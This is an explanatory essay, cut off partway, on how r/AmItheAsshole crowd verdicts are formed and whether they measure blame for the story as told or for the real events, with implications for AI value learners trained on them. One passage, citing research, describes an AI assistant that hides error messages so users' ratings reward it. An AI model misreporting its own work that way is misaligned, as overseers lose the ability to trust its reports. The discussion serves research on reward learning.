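# Whether crowd verdicts judge the story as told or the events behind it

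## How a forum turns a personal story into a verdict

r/AmItheAsshole is a forum on the website Reddit where people describe a conflict from their own lives and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. The photographer Marc Beaulac started it in 2013, and by August 2026 it had 24.5 million members. Because each story ends up with a public judgment attached, researchers have collected the posts by the hundred thousand as a record of everyday moral opinion, and some have trained AI models on them. What that record contains depends on how the forum produces it.

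Beaulac's own first post shows the difficulty of judging a quarrel from one party's account. As retold in *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* (Reagle, 2025), Beaulac worked long hours in an office where he had to wear a suit. A coworker who was there less often came in wearing "designer clothes fit for going to the beach" and announced that it was too cold. He told her to put on a sweater and left the air conditioning on. Beaulac is both the poster (the person who writes the post) and a party to the quarrel. He is therefore a partial narrator, one who has a stake in the judgment and may choose facts and words to suit it. The word "designer" has no bearing on how cold the office was and is an example of spin, wording that favours the narrator without changing the reported facts.

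The narrator may also have omitted a fact relevant to blame, but a reader cannot tell that from the post. Gordon's *How ‘Am I the Asshole?’ became the internet’s most profound query* describes the same dispute as a standoff between the men of the office, who all had to wear suits, and the women, who did not. That is a rather different quarrel from one between a hard-working man and one underdressed colleague. So the story as told (the facts and wording in the post, taken at face value) can differ from the underlying events (what happened between the people involved, reported or not) even if nobody lies.

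### From post to label

*Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022) explains that a post's title must begin with "AITA", for "Am I the asshole?", or "WIBTA", for "Would I be the asshole?" In a WIBTA post, readers judge something the poster has not yet done. The story is typically about four hundred words long. Moderators ban stories about violence, romance, sex, health and revenge, so many of the remaining stories are about weddings, in-laws, flatmates and bills.

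Readers answer in comments, and a comment can carry one of five acronyms. Each acronym is a vote, or verdict, on who was in the wrong. The post's final label is the crowd verdict. The last column of the table gives the share of each crowd verdict in the bot's records for 1 November 2022 to 3 April 2023, a period with roughly 42,000 labelled posts.

| Vote | Stands for | Who is in the wrong | Share of crowd verdicts |
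|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | not the asshole | the other party | 72% |
| YTA | you are the asshole | the poster | 16% |
| NAH | no assholes here | nobody | 5% |
| ESH | everyone sucks here | everybody | 4% |
| INFO | more information needed | undecided | 2% |

(The records list the last 1% only as "manual".)

Readers vote mostly by upvoting comments. Under the forum's guidelines, they upvote comments whose verdict they agree with and downvote only spam, harassment and digressions (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025, *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*). After 18 hours, a bot adds the crowd verdict to the post as a tag, which Reddit calls flair. Discussion can continue, but later votes don't change the verdict. About half of the comments in the 6,366 threads that Goglia and colleagues downloaded contained no verdict. The bot also ignores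 comments that contain two different verdicts.

Published descriptions disagree about what the bot computes. Nguyen and colleagues, who refer to the forum's FAQ, say the crowd verdict is the vote in the highest-scoring comment. *The blame game* (2023), a study of how readers assign blame, gives the same rule. Goglia and colleagues, who link to the forum's rules page, say the bot adds up the upvotes of all comments carrying each acronym. According to Diggit Magazine's *r/AmItheAsshole*, the bot goes through every comment and works out the most popular judgment.

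Taking the verdict from the top comment can give the opposite result from adding up the upvotes for each verdict. Suppose the top comment is an NTA ("not the asshole") vote with 900 upvotes, and the next three are YTA ("you're the asshole") votes with 400 each. The verdict is NTA under the top-comment rule, but YTA by 1,200 to 900 when the upvotes are added up.

The forum probably takes its verdict from the top comment. The two descriptions of this rule are specific and agree with each other, and the forum also gives the top comment's author a point towards a comic rank, from "Partassipant" at one point up to "Galasstic Overlord" at 1,500. The rule isn't certain, though, and the moderators could have changed the method over the years. If the rule is as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, a crowd verdict is one commenter's verdict that other readers liked best, perhaps for its wording or jokes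 as well as its judgment.

### What posters and readers have to go by

According to the forum's description, which Gordon quotes, posters should "give us both sides of the story". Under the rules that Reagle quotes, the forum is a place "for arbitration", and commenters' main task is to "assign blame and pass judgment". In ordinary arbitration each party presents its own side, but here the poster presents both, usually without the other person knowing.

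Some people post to be reassured rather than judged. In WHYY's *What's fueling the rise of AITA*, a man named Carson, who had posted about a disappointing present from his parents, admits that he never really thought he was the jerk. He wanted to blow off steam and get "some reassurance that they were in the wrong", which he got.

The description and the rules that Gordon and Reagle quote don't tell readers to take a post as true. Judging truthfulness is mostly the moderators' job. *The blame game* notes that they delete posts they judge untruthful, but they told Gordon that they set a high bar, "beyond a reasonable doubt", and ask themselves whether the behaviour is too bizarre or too idiotic to believe. At the time, 18 volunteer moderators handled about 850 new threads a day. A plausible story with a missing fact would pass their test. A reader who votes on it may be accepting the facts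 for the sake of argument, believing them, or correcting for the poster's self-interest, and the vote looks the same in each case.

INFO is the only vote that lets a reader decline to judge on the account given. Its 2% share is weak evidence that readers find the stories sufficient, because it shows only that a request for facts is rarely the leading response to a post after 18 hours, not how many readers asked for more. Some will have asked and received an answer from the poster in the comments, after which later readers could vote on a fuller story. A reader who suspects that something is missing can also vote YTA without asking. A question also has little time to become the top comment, since in the same five months the comment that ended up on top appeared on average 14.5 minutes after the post.

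Researchers then usually remove the INFO votes. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) excludes INFO posts and merges the remaining four labels into two, counting ESH as YTA and NAH as NTA. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) does the same to 126,716 individual comments, and *The blame game* keeps only YTA and NTA. This is a sensible way to get a yes-or-no variable, but it discards the only vote in which a reader explicitly flags a gap in the story.

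The 72% for NTA is just as hard to interpret. Most people who worry enough to ask may have behaved well, people like Carson may post mainly when they expect to win, or biased narrators may tell their stories well. Counting labels can't separate these explanations, because all of them predict many NTA verdicts. The share also varies by year, and Nguyen and colleagues found 65% NTA in 2018 and 55% in 2019.

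### Readers who see each other's votes

A crowd verdict can look like strong evidence because so many people agree on it. In the data from *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*, the winning label received an average of 84% to 88% of the votes, depending on the group of posts. Agreement that high would be impressive if the readers had each decided alone.

Averaging many readers' judgments removes much less error when their errors are correlated. Suppose each reader's judgment has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two readers have correlation ρ. The average of n judgments then has an error variance of σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. With ρ = 0, a thousand readers reduce the variance to σ²/1000. With ρ = 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, the variance never falls below σ²/5, and a thousand readers reduce it about as much as five independent readers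 would.

There are at least two reasons for voters' errors on the forum to be correlated. Everyone reads the same text by the same partial narrator, so an omitted fact misleads them all in the same direction, and adding votes does not recover it. Readers can also see what others have written before they vote. The eventual top comment is typically posted within 15 minutes, so most people who arrive later see a popular judgment alongside the story.

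In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized experiment to test how much seeing other people's votes matters. They took 135 posts from the forum, which had 54,827 verdicts in total, and recruited 2,159 survey participants. Each participant read two of the dilemmas, gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it. One group then learned what share of the forum's voters agreed and disagreed with them. A second group learned how certain the voters on each side had sounded, a third got both kinds of information, and a control group did a topic-selection task instead. Everyone then answered again, without having seen any arguments.

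Chen and colleagues call a judgment weakened if the participant switched verdict or lost confidence. This happened in 5.3% of cases in the control group, 15.9% when participants saw only how the vote split, 10.6% when they saw only certainty information, and 12.1% when they saw both. Seeing the split also made some participants more confident. Among those who could still become more confident, 25.9% of the participants who saw the split did, compared with 8.6% of the control group.

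These figures do not carry over directly to the forum. They may overstate the crowd's influence there, because the 15.9% counts losses of confidence as well as changed verdicts, and the researchers deliberately included more than the usual share of divisive posts, which exposed participants to more disagreement. They may also understate it, because participants had to commit to a verdict before seeing the tally, while a forum reader who scrolls straight to the comments has no first opinion to defend and finds arguments there as well as numbers. The experiment does show that a tally without reasons shifts some people's judgments about this kind of story.

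People who see the label don't necessarily follow it. Goglia and colleagues compared verdicts before and after the bot published the label in 4,695 threads with about 4 million comments. Later commenters mostly kept to the label's general direction, favourable or unfavourable, but they voted less often and spread their votes over the other available options. Goglia and colleagues interpret this as anti-conformity. But only 1% of users voted again after the label appeared, so the comparison is largely between different people, and those who join an argument that is already settled may be unrepresentative. Their votes also come too late to affect the label, so the influence that matters for the crowd verdict occurs in the first 18 hours, when users can already see the comments and how popular they are.

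### Posts with no events behind them

The posts discussed so far, however one-sided, describe real conflicts, but others are invented. Reagle (2025), in *Dear Internet, Am I the Asshole?*, a talk on the history of advice columns, traces such hoaxes back to 1693, when Elkanah Settle wrote to *The Athenian Mercury* under a false name, saw the letter printed with thanks, and then exposed the trick in a comedy. The American columnist Ann Landers fell for an invented letter about houseplants in 1978. On Reddit, a self-described troll published a handbook in 2020 that recounts 77 hoaxes across 16 forums.

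Reagle's main example is a series of posts from 2022 that began on Reddit's relationship and legal advice forums. A woman wrote that her five-year-old daughter was not biologically hers or her husband's, because the hospital had switched two babies. Within 51 days, by her account, the family had repeated the genetic tests, hired a lawyer and a private investigator, found their biological child, settled with the hospital and started adoption proceedings. Her posts came down from three forums, and one was tagged as a suspected fake. She had also written that her husband recognised their story on a particular YouTube channel, but Reagle found no such story there. Mostly, the pace of the plot gave her away, so an invented quarrel about a wedding guest list would be much harder to detect.

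Good figures on fake posts are therefore scarce. r/AmItheAsshole's moderators told Gordon that the number of fakes is "probably more than we'd all hope for". Machine-written text is easier to measure, at least roughly. For *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran a detector over posts and comments from 51 Reddit forums, covering 2022 to 2024. Their sample included r/AITAH, a splinter forum with looser moderation, but not r/AmItheAsshole itself. They counted only texts of at least 250 tokens (word pieces) that the detector rated at least 99% likely to be machine-written.

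By that strict standard, the quarterly share of machine-written posts peaked at between 3% and 8%, depending on the type of forum. In the category that contains r/AITAH, no forum went above 4.2%. Lowering the threshold from 99% to 95% doubled the overall estimate, so these figures are closer to minimums than to best estimates. They also stop at the end of 2024. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, gives a more recent figure of around 5% for Reddit as a whole.

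A blog post by the vendor Stan Ventures gives a far higher estimate, reporting that Reddit moderators believe AI tools may have written or "enhanced" nearly half of all submissions. This is a second-hand guess, and it includes people who ran a true story through a grammar checker. It may still be consistent with the detector studies, which measure text that a machine produced more or less whole. The share on r/AmItheAsshole in 2026 could plausibly lie anywhere in a wide range.

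Readers do not seem to filter out machine-written posts. On r/AITAH, La Cava and colleagues found four quarters in which machine-written and human posts differed clearly in score (upvotes minus downvotes), and the machine-written posts scored higher on average. The effect was small. In a random pairing of one post of each kind, the machine-written post was about 15 percentage points more likely to score higher than to score lower.

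Chatbot-written posts and invented posts cause different problems. If someone asks a chatbot to write up a real quarrel, the events happened, but some of the spin may be the chatbot's rather than the poster's. When a quarrel is invented, even by someone who types every word by hand, the crowd verdict can be right or wrong only about the story. Readers can still judge the story, as they can judge a character in a novel, and the forum's bot labels the post like any other.

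### The question for a system that learns from the votes

In machine learning, a label is the answer attached to an example, used to train a model or to score it. When researchers pair posts from the forum with their crowd verdicts, the verdicts become labels. A value learner is a system that infers what people think is right or wrong from their judgments or choices. One example is Delphi, a research prototype that outputs moral judgments about conduct described in one line and was trained partly on material from the forum.

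Whoever builds such a system also has to assume that the label measures some quantity, called the target. If the target is blame for the underlying events, then spin and omitted facts put errors into the labels, the errors tend to favour the poster, and a hoax has no correct label. A value learner trained on such labels may learn to side with whoever is telling the story. If the target is blame within the story as told, an omitted fact is no error and a hoax is as good an example as a true account. But the value learner then gets no practice with disputed facts, which most real quarrels involve. Readers may also partly judge the poster for how sorry or smug they sound.

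Readers who vote NTA could be judging the story, the events or the teller, and the vote alone doesn't show which.

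## An invented post and four ways to read it

"My roommate screamed at me for eating one of her yogurts."

This post and all the probabilities used with it are invented. Two histories could lie behind it. In one, the poster ate a single yogurt. In the other, the poster has been taking the roommate's food for months, and this yogurt was the latest. The sentence is true either way, so a poster with the habit has omitted a fact but has not lied.

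Suppose 10% of readers would vote YTA if they knew it was a single yogurt, and 90% would if they knew it was a habit. These numbers describe the readers' norms, meaning how they judge the conduct when they know what happened. Readers of the post don't know which history is true, and how they handle that uncertainty affects the vote as much as their norms do.

### What the vote could be measuring

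Write s for the story as told, e for the underlying events, and b(e) for blame, the share of readers who would vote YTA if they knew that e had happened. E[b(e) | s] is the average blame over all the events a reader thinks possible, weighted by how likely each is given the story. A vote could then track any of four targets:

- Blame given the story as told, b(s). The reader treats the post as a complete account and judges that.
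- Expected blame given the inferred events, E[b(e) | s]. The reader takes the poster's words literally but allows for facts the poster may have left out.
- Expected blame after allowing for spin, E[b(e) | s′], where s′ is the story with neutral wording in place of slanted wording. The reader allows for omissions and also doubts that "screamed" means screamed.
- The narrator's character, P(c | s), where c means that the poster is a self-serving person. The reader judges the poster by how they tell the story, and the yogurt hardly matters.

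Readers have only the post, so they can't vote on the blame for what really happened in the kitchen. The second and third targets are estimates of that blame.

### Working through the numbers

The reader who takes the story as told has the easiest job. The post mentions one yogurt, so b(s) = 0.10.

Before reading the details, a reader who infers omitted facts starts with a prior probability, say 0.3, that the poster has a habit. Suppose a poster with the habit leaves it out 90% of the time. A poster without one has nothing to leave out. The probability of an unmentioned habit is then 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability of no habit is 0.70. The poster's silence alone lowers the probability of a habit only from 0.30 to 0.27/0.97 = 0.28, because posters with the habit are almost as likely to be silent about it as posters without it.

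The scream is much stronger evidence. Suppose the roommate screams with probability 0.6 if there is a habit and 0.1 if there isn't. Then:

P(habit | s) = (0.27 × 0.6) / (0.27 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 0.1) = 0.162 / 0.232 = 0.70

E[b(e) | s] = 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.66

The next reader suspects that the poster would write "screamed" for any objection at all, including a sigh. Suppose the roommate objects in some way with probability 0.9 if there is a habit and 0.5 if there isn't. Only these two numbers change:

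P(habit | s′) = (0.27 × 0.9) / (0.27 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.5) = 0.243 / 0.593 = 0.41

E[b(e) | s′] = 0.41 × 0.9 + 0.59 × 0.1 = 0.43

The reader who judges character asks what kind of person writes "screamed". Suppose this reader starts with a 0.4 probability that the narrator is self-serving, and that self-serving narrators use the word 50% of the time and fair ones 10%. The probability that the narrator is self-serving, given the word, is then P(c | s) = (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.20 / 0.26 = 0.77.

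| What readers judge | Result | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| The story as told | 0.10 | NTA |
| Inferred events, "screamed" taken literally | 0.66 | YTA |
| Inferred events, "screamed" taken as any objection | 0.43 | NTA |
| The narrator's character | 0.77 | YTA |

The last column treats each result as the share of readers who vote YTA, as if each reader settled on one possibility with those odds and voted accordingly. If readers instead all voted on whichever history they thought more likely, the YTA share would rise to 90% in the second row and fall to 10% in the third, but the labels would be the same.

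### The label flips, and distrust works in both directions

The readers in the first three rows of the table have the same norms about yogurts, but the majority label flips twice because they treat the text differently.

In the third row, a reader who distrusts both the poster's silence and the poster's wording ends up kinder to the poster than a reader who distrusts only the silence. The literal scream was the main evidence of a habit, because it is six times as likely with a habit as without one, while an objection of some kind is less than twice as likely. A reader who takes "screamed" to mean only that the roommate objected somehow has less reason to think that the roommate had had enough. Discounting spin can therefore weaken the case that the poster left something out, so scepticism about the narrator doesn't move every vote the same way.

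Most readers would probably take a position between the two extremes. Suppose narrators always write "screamed" when there was a scream, and also write it for a fraction q of milder objections. Expected blame then falls from 0.66 at q = 0 to 0.43 at q = 1, crossing 0.5 at q = 0.46. Two readers who agree about everything else could vote differently because one thinks posters exaggerate 40% of milder objections and the other thinks 50%.

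With these numbers, the estimate barely changes if a reader also assumes that anyone who exaggerates like this would hide a habit. It rises from 0.43 to 0.45 if the narrator would always hide one, because the assumed omission rate was already 90%. A lower omission rate matters much more. A reader who takes "screamed" literally but thinks that only 10% of posters with a habit would leave it out arrives at 0.26 instead of 0.66. Experiments on disputes heard from one side could test whether real readers make any such correction.

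The poster presumably chose "screamed" to make the roommate look bad. But the word hurts the poster's case with readers who try to infer what happened, and "complained" would have worked better with them.

### One vote share, many crowds

Researchers who collect forum labels face the calculation in reverse. They see the votes and want the norms. Suppose that 66% of readers vote YTA on the yogurt post. If p is the probability that readers give to a habit, then

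YTA share = (1 − p) × b(single yogurt) + p × b(habit)

Even if the researchers somehow know that b(habit) is 0.9, two unknowns remain and there is only one equation. Every row here produces the same 66%:

| Probability readers give to a habit | Blame for a single yogurt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 |

The first row describes trusting readers with a strict rule about other people's yogurts, while the last describes suspicious readers with a lenient one. A million more votes would make the 66% more precise but wouldn't show which row is correct. If a value learner picked the first row when the last was correct, it would conclude that most people condemn eating one yogurt when hardly anyone does.

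Economists know this problem well. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) uses two decision problems to show that different mixes of preferences and expectations can produce the same choices. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2021) identifies the same problem in research on discrimination. An employer who treats a group worse may dislike its members or hold false beliefs about them, and researchers who overlook the false beliefs will misclassify the behaviour as dislike. The paper introduces "isodiscrimination curves", the sets of preferences and beliefs that generate the same level of discrimination. The four readings in the yogurt table are points on a curve of that kind.

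Decision theorists faced the reverse problem when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets. Someone who bets on rain may expect rain, or may have more use for money if it rains. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) explains that bets reveal beliefs only if one assumes that money is worth the same to the person whether or not it rains. Leonard Savage, who helped found the field, admitted that the problem was serious but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

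### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

The yogurt table already relies on the assumptions that readers have norms, form beliefs and combine the two sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without such assumptions. Their observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to know what the person values. They represent the values as a reward function R, which scores actions. Everything that turns values into behaviour, including reasoning, mistakes and biases, is part of a "planner" p. If the observed behaviour is π, the observer is looking for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

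Their first theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner makes the two fit. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

On the forum, R would be the readers' norms, π their votes on every possible post, and p whatever turns the norms into votes, such as suspicion of narrators or a liking for funny comments. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three absurd pairs of p and R that fit any behaviour perfectly. In the forum's version of the first, readers have no norms and vote by reflex. In the second, their norms are simply to vote exactly as they do, so they never make a mistake. In the third, their norms are the opposite of those in the second, and they always vote against them.

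Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably identify a person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of values and planner by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and they show that in any reasonable programming language the absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit. They conjecture, with an informal argument, that the explanation people would actually endorse is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. They also show that flipping the sign of both the values and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so a preference for simplicity doesn't distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

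Votes still have some value as evidence despite the theorem. People infer each other's values from behaviour all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these don't come from observation alone. For the forum, assuming that readers vote according to expected blame rules out readers who vote against their own norms, but choosing a row in the yogurt table also requires information about what readers believe.

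### Assumptions and experiments that would help

One useful assumption is that readers apply the same norms to different posts. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) works out when this helps for people who rate an AI system's behaviour. In its model, a rating is the sum of the features the rater believes are present, each weighted by how much the rater values it. The formula for the YTA share has the same form, with "single yogurt" and "habit" as the features. If the researchers know the readers' beliefs, each post gives them one equation about the norms.

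Suppose a second post says only "I ate one of my roommate's yogurts". It doesn't mention her reaction, so readers put the probability of a habit at 0.28, and 32% vote YTA. The two posts together give

0.66 = 0.30 × b(single yogurt) + 0.70 × b(habit)

0.32 = 0.72 × b(single yogurt) + 0.28 × b(habit)

and the solution is about 0.1 for the single yogurt and 0.9 for the habit. This works because readers believe different things about the two posts. Had both posts made a habit equally likely, the second equation would have repeated the first.

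*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that even knowing raters' beliefs exactly isn't always enough to infer their values, because in some settings different values would produce identical ratings. Where no such ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the beliefs cause only small mistakes about the values. In four simulated cases, ordinary training on the ratings led to the wrong behaviour every time, while training that took the raters' beliefs into account led to the best behaviour in three.

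So someone has to find out what readers believe. Bohren and colleagues examine three methods: varying how much information people get, asking them for their beliefs, and giving them accurate information. The third would settle the question for the yogurt post. If readers learned that both roommates agree it was the first yogurt, the trusting, strict crowd would stay at 66% YTA, while the suspicious, lenient crowd would drop to 10%. Asking readers how likely they think a habit is would also help. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) explains that each additional kind of feedback can rule out some of the values that fitted the others.

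Some evidence suggests that experimenters can shift beliefs of this sort. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied people who compare two short stretches of an AI agent's behaviour. In their illustration, a car can take a quick road along a cliff or a slow one inland, and the better choice depends on how well one thinks the car will drive. Priming people with a different view of the agent's abilities had a statistically significant effect on their preferences. In a forum version, experimenters could tell one group of readers that posters usually leave things out and another that they rarely do, then show both groups the same post.

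Designing such an experiment still requires a guess about which bias is at work. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. A user who fails to notice one success in five chooses exactly like an accurate user in a world where every option succeeds a fifth less often, so an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than chance at telling them apart. Forcing an option to fail many times in a row exposes a user with confirmation bias, who explains the failures away and sticks with the option. It doesn't expose the user who overlooks successes, because that user sees failures as accurately as anyone else.

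The yogurt test has a similar limit. Confirming that it was the first yogurt removes the suspicion of a habit, but readers who dislike the poster's tone will still dislike it, and some may not believe the confirmation. A YTA share that stays at 66% would best fit a strict rule about yogurts, but it wouldn't prove that readers are applying one.

### Taking a story as true in court

With b(s), we judge as if a party to a quarrel had told us everything. Courts do something very similar, for good reason. Still, b(s) can seem the least realistic of the four targets, because nobody really believes that the party has told them everything.

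In the United States, a defendant can ask a court at the outset to dismiss a lawsuit because the complaint, even if true, doesn't describe a wrong for which the defendant would be legally liable. A judge ruling on such a motion assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true. The leading modern case is *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009, via Justia). Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani Muslim whom federal agents arrested after the September 11 attacks, sued former attorney general John Ashcroft and FBI director Robert Mueller, among others. He alleged that they had approved harsh conditions for him because of his race, religion and national origin. The Supreme Court wrote that Iqbal's account of his treatment in prison "could, if proved," show unconstitutional misconduct by some officials, without saying whether the account was true.

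Fact-finding comes later, if the case survives. The federal rule on findings, which EDRM's *Rule 52* reproduces, doesn't require a court to state findings of fact when it rules on such a motion. A judge can hold that a story describes a wrong without deciding whether the events occurred. A reader who votes on the yogurt post as written can do the same without being naive.

The justices disagreed about how much of Iqbal's story to accept as true. The majority of five accepted his specific factual claims, such as that the FBI under Mueller had arrested thousands of Arab Muslim men. It refused to accept what it called bare conclusions, including the claim that Ashcroft was the "principal architect" of a discriminatory policy. It then asked whether the remaining facts made discrimination plausible, decided that a lawful search for people linked to the attackers was more likely, and ruled the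 complaint insufficient. Justice Souter, writing for the four dissenters, replied that a court must take the allegations as true however sceptical it is. He made an exception only for fantastic allegations, such as claims about little green men or a recent trip to Pluto.

A reader who followed Souter would give the yogurt post 0.10. The majority's method is closer to that of the reader who gives it 0.66, because that reader also accepts the stated fact, the scream, and then asks what most likely explains it. The match is loose, since the majority insisted that its test was not a "probability requirement". Still, even professionals with a written rule find it hard to judge only the story as told.

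The forum also lacks the stages that make the court's practice safe. A plaintiff who survives the motion has won only the right to continue, and the defendant then gets to answer, but the roommate never gets to answer on the forum. The court comparison shows that b(s) is a coherent thing to judge, but it doesn't show whether forum readers are judging it.

### Which target should a value learner want?

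The narrator's character is the hardest target to defend. Judging it has some use, since an adviser who knows that a narrator is self-serving will check the story more carefully, but it isn't a judgment of the conduct. A self-serving person can be in the right in a dispute about a yogurt, and a fair-minded person who has just been shouted at may write "screamed" because it happened. In the example, 23% of the people who use "screamed" are fair narrators. A value learner trained on such votes would learn to penalise a style of writing, which would put people who write bluntly or in a second language at a disadvantage. The research on 38,060 posts addresses how far actual readers judge posters as people.

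The case for allowing for spin is stronger. Two posters who did the same thing should get the same judgment even if one is better with words, and a value learner that ignores slanted words is harder to manipulate. But some roommates do scream, and a learner that reads every "screamed" as "objected" discards real evidence. The right amount of discounting depends on how often narrators exaggerate, which nobody knows for the forum.

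Expected blame given the inferred events is the natural choice if the aim is to be right about what happened between two people. A sensible friend would judge the same way. Given the example's assumptions, 70% of the people who post that sentence do have the habit, and telling all of them that they did nothing wrong would be bad advice. But the label mixes a norm about yogurts with a guess about the sort of people who post on the forum, and that guess doesn't apply in other settings. Suppose a household assistant has a complete record of the fridge and knows that the poster took one yogurt, once. The right figure is 0.10, yet an assistant that had learned 0.66 as the blame for eating a yogurt would side with the roommate. The readers' guesses may also contain prejudices about who tends to lie, and the assistant would learn those as moral norms.

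Blame given the story as told avoids this mixture. It pairs facts with a judgment of them, so the learner can apply the norm wherever the facts are known. This reading fails when a system applies the norm to an unchecked account. A chatbot given only the poster's side would answer 0.10 to everyone, including the 70% with the habit.

The failure gets worse if the system can influence the story. Lang and colleagues describe an AI assistant that installs software for a user and can hide the error messages. If the user sees a clean log and isn't suspicious enough, the user's ratings reward the assistant for hiding failures. Likewise, a system rewarded with NTA votes on its own account of its conduct would benefit from leaving out the habit. Suspicious readers would partly protect against this, which is a reason to want votes that reflect inferred events.

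On balance, b(s) is the best target for a value learner that has some other way of establishing facts, because norms and facts are easier to correct when kept separate. Unlike the people who scraped the forum, someone who can commission new labels could get both by telling readers to treat the stated facts as complete, then asking them separately what they think really happened.

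## Disputes heard from one side

The yogurt example assumed that a narrator would leave out a damaging fact 90% of the time and that suspicious readers would allow for such omissions correctly. Nobody has measured either behaviour on the forum, but psychologists have studied both in the laboratory. Their experiments suggest that people who describe a quarrel from one party's position slant it in that party's favour, mainly by leaving things out, and that readers who know they have heard only one side still don't allow enough for the other.

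### What narrators leave out

Real quarrels rarely come with a record to check people's accounts against. Stillwell and Baumeister (1997), in *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories*, avoided this problem by having participants read a story while identifying with either its victim or its perpetrator, and then retell it in their own words.

In all three studies, victims and perpetrators distorted the story to about the same extent, and both distorted it significantly more than control participants did. In one study, participants told the story again three to five days later. In another, the researchers asked some participants to be as accurate as possible. Participants' roles still made a difference, though the request may have reduced distortion a little.

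Most of the distortion was omission. Perpetrators left out facts that made the offence look serious or themselves look responsible, and they embellished the mitigating circumstances and their own kind acts. Victims dwelt on how bad the offence was and played down anything the perpetrator had done right. Henderson's *Unmasking Malevolence*, a review of Baumeister's book *Evil*, gives examples from an experiment of the same design. Perpetrators stressed that they had been under severe strain at the time, which victims tended to leave out, and they often left out the lasting effects that victims stressed.

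These participants had nothing at stake, yet a few minutes of identifying with a character was enough to change what they reported. Someone describing their own marriage has far more reason to shade the story, so the laboratory result may understate the bias in forum posts. But posters write for strangers who can ask awkward questions, which might make them more careful. A significant difference from a control group isn't enough to work out how often people leave facts out, so the 90% in the yogurt example remains a guess.

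A poster's role isn't always clear. Someone who asks whether they were in the wrong is accused, at least in their own mind, but many posts are mostly about what the other person did. The yogurt poster ate the food and also got screamed at. Since people in both roles distorted the story about equally, readers can't correct for the distortion by identifying the injured party and believing them.

In *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict*, Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman (1990) collected participants' accounts of real quarrels, both ones where they had angered someone and ones where someone had angered them. When participants had caused the anger, they generally presented their behaviour as understandable and the incident as closed. When they were the angry ones, they tended to describe the other person's behaviour as arbitrary or incomprehensible, and the incident as part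 of a longer history and still doing harm.

No record exists of what happened in any of these incidents, and the two kinds of account describe different ones. People may simply remember small, isolated offences they committed and large ones they suffered. The 1997 experiments avoid this problem because everyone started from the same text.

The earlier study still offers a useful explanation, which closely matches the yogurt post. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that a victim may stifle their anger several times and finally react to the whole series of provocations, while the perpetrator notices only the latest one and regards the reaction as unjustified. If that is common, a poster who had done this repeatedly could leave out the earlier yogurts in good faith, because they wouldn't think of them as part of the story. A rule requiring honesty would do little to prevent this kind of omission.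 The explanation also gives some support to the reader who took the scream as evidence of earlier incidents.

Telling a story with a slant can change what the teller remembers, too. In *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories*, participants read a story, wrote a biased letter about one of its characters and later tried to remember the original. Their errors were biased in the same direction as their letters. In one experiment this happened even though the biased letters contained the same amount and kinds of information as neutral ones. A poster who has complained to friends before posting may therefore be relying on a memory changed by those conversations, and will rely on the same memory when a commenter asks for more information.

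People in different roles judge the same conduct differently, even when they have identical facts. In one experiment from *I and My Friends are Good People*, about 200 participants each read a short description of rude behaviour and imagined themselves as either the rude person or the target. Those in the rude person's role rated the behaviour 4.52 on average, and those in the target's role rated it 3.74, with higher numbers meaning a more favourable view. The difference is modest, at 0.39 standard deviations, but the participants had no chance to omit anything. A poster who reports every fact may still describe the facts more mildly than the other party would.

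A one-sided account can also favor the other person. *How Storytelling Shapes Memory and Impressions of Relationship Events* cites work by Murray and Holmes, who found that people given a reason to doubt their partners told stories that made the doubt less threatening. A poster who wants to stay married may leave out the worst of what a spouse did. Readers who always adjust their judgment in the other person's favor would end up further from the truth with such a post.

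### Predicting how twenty jurors voted

The most direct evidence on whether readers correct for one-sided accounts comes from *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996). In the study, 137 students read summaries of two civil, two criminal and two child custody disputes, all adapted from real ones. Some students served as jurors. For every dispute, they read a neutral background paragraph and both sides' arguments, then voted for one side. The others read only the background for two disputes, the background and the plaintiff's arguments for two, and the background and the defendant's arguments for two. All the students predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff.

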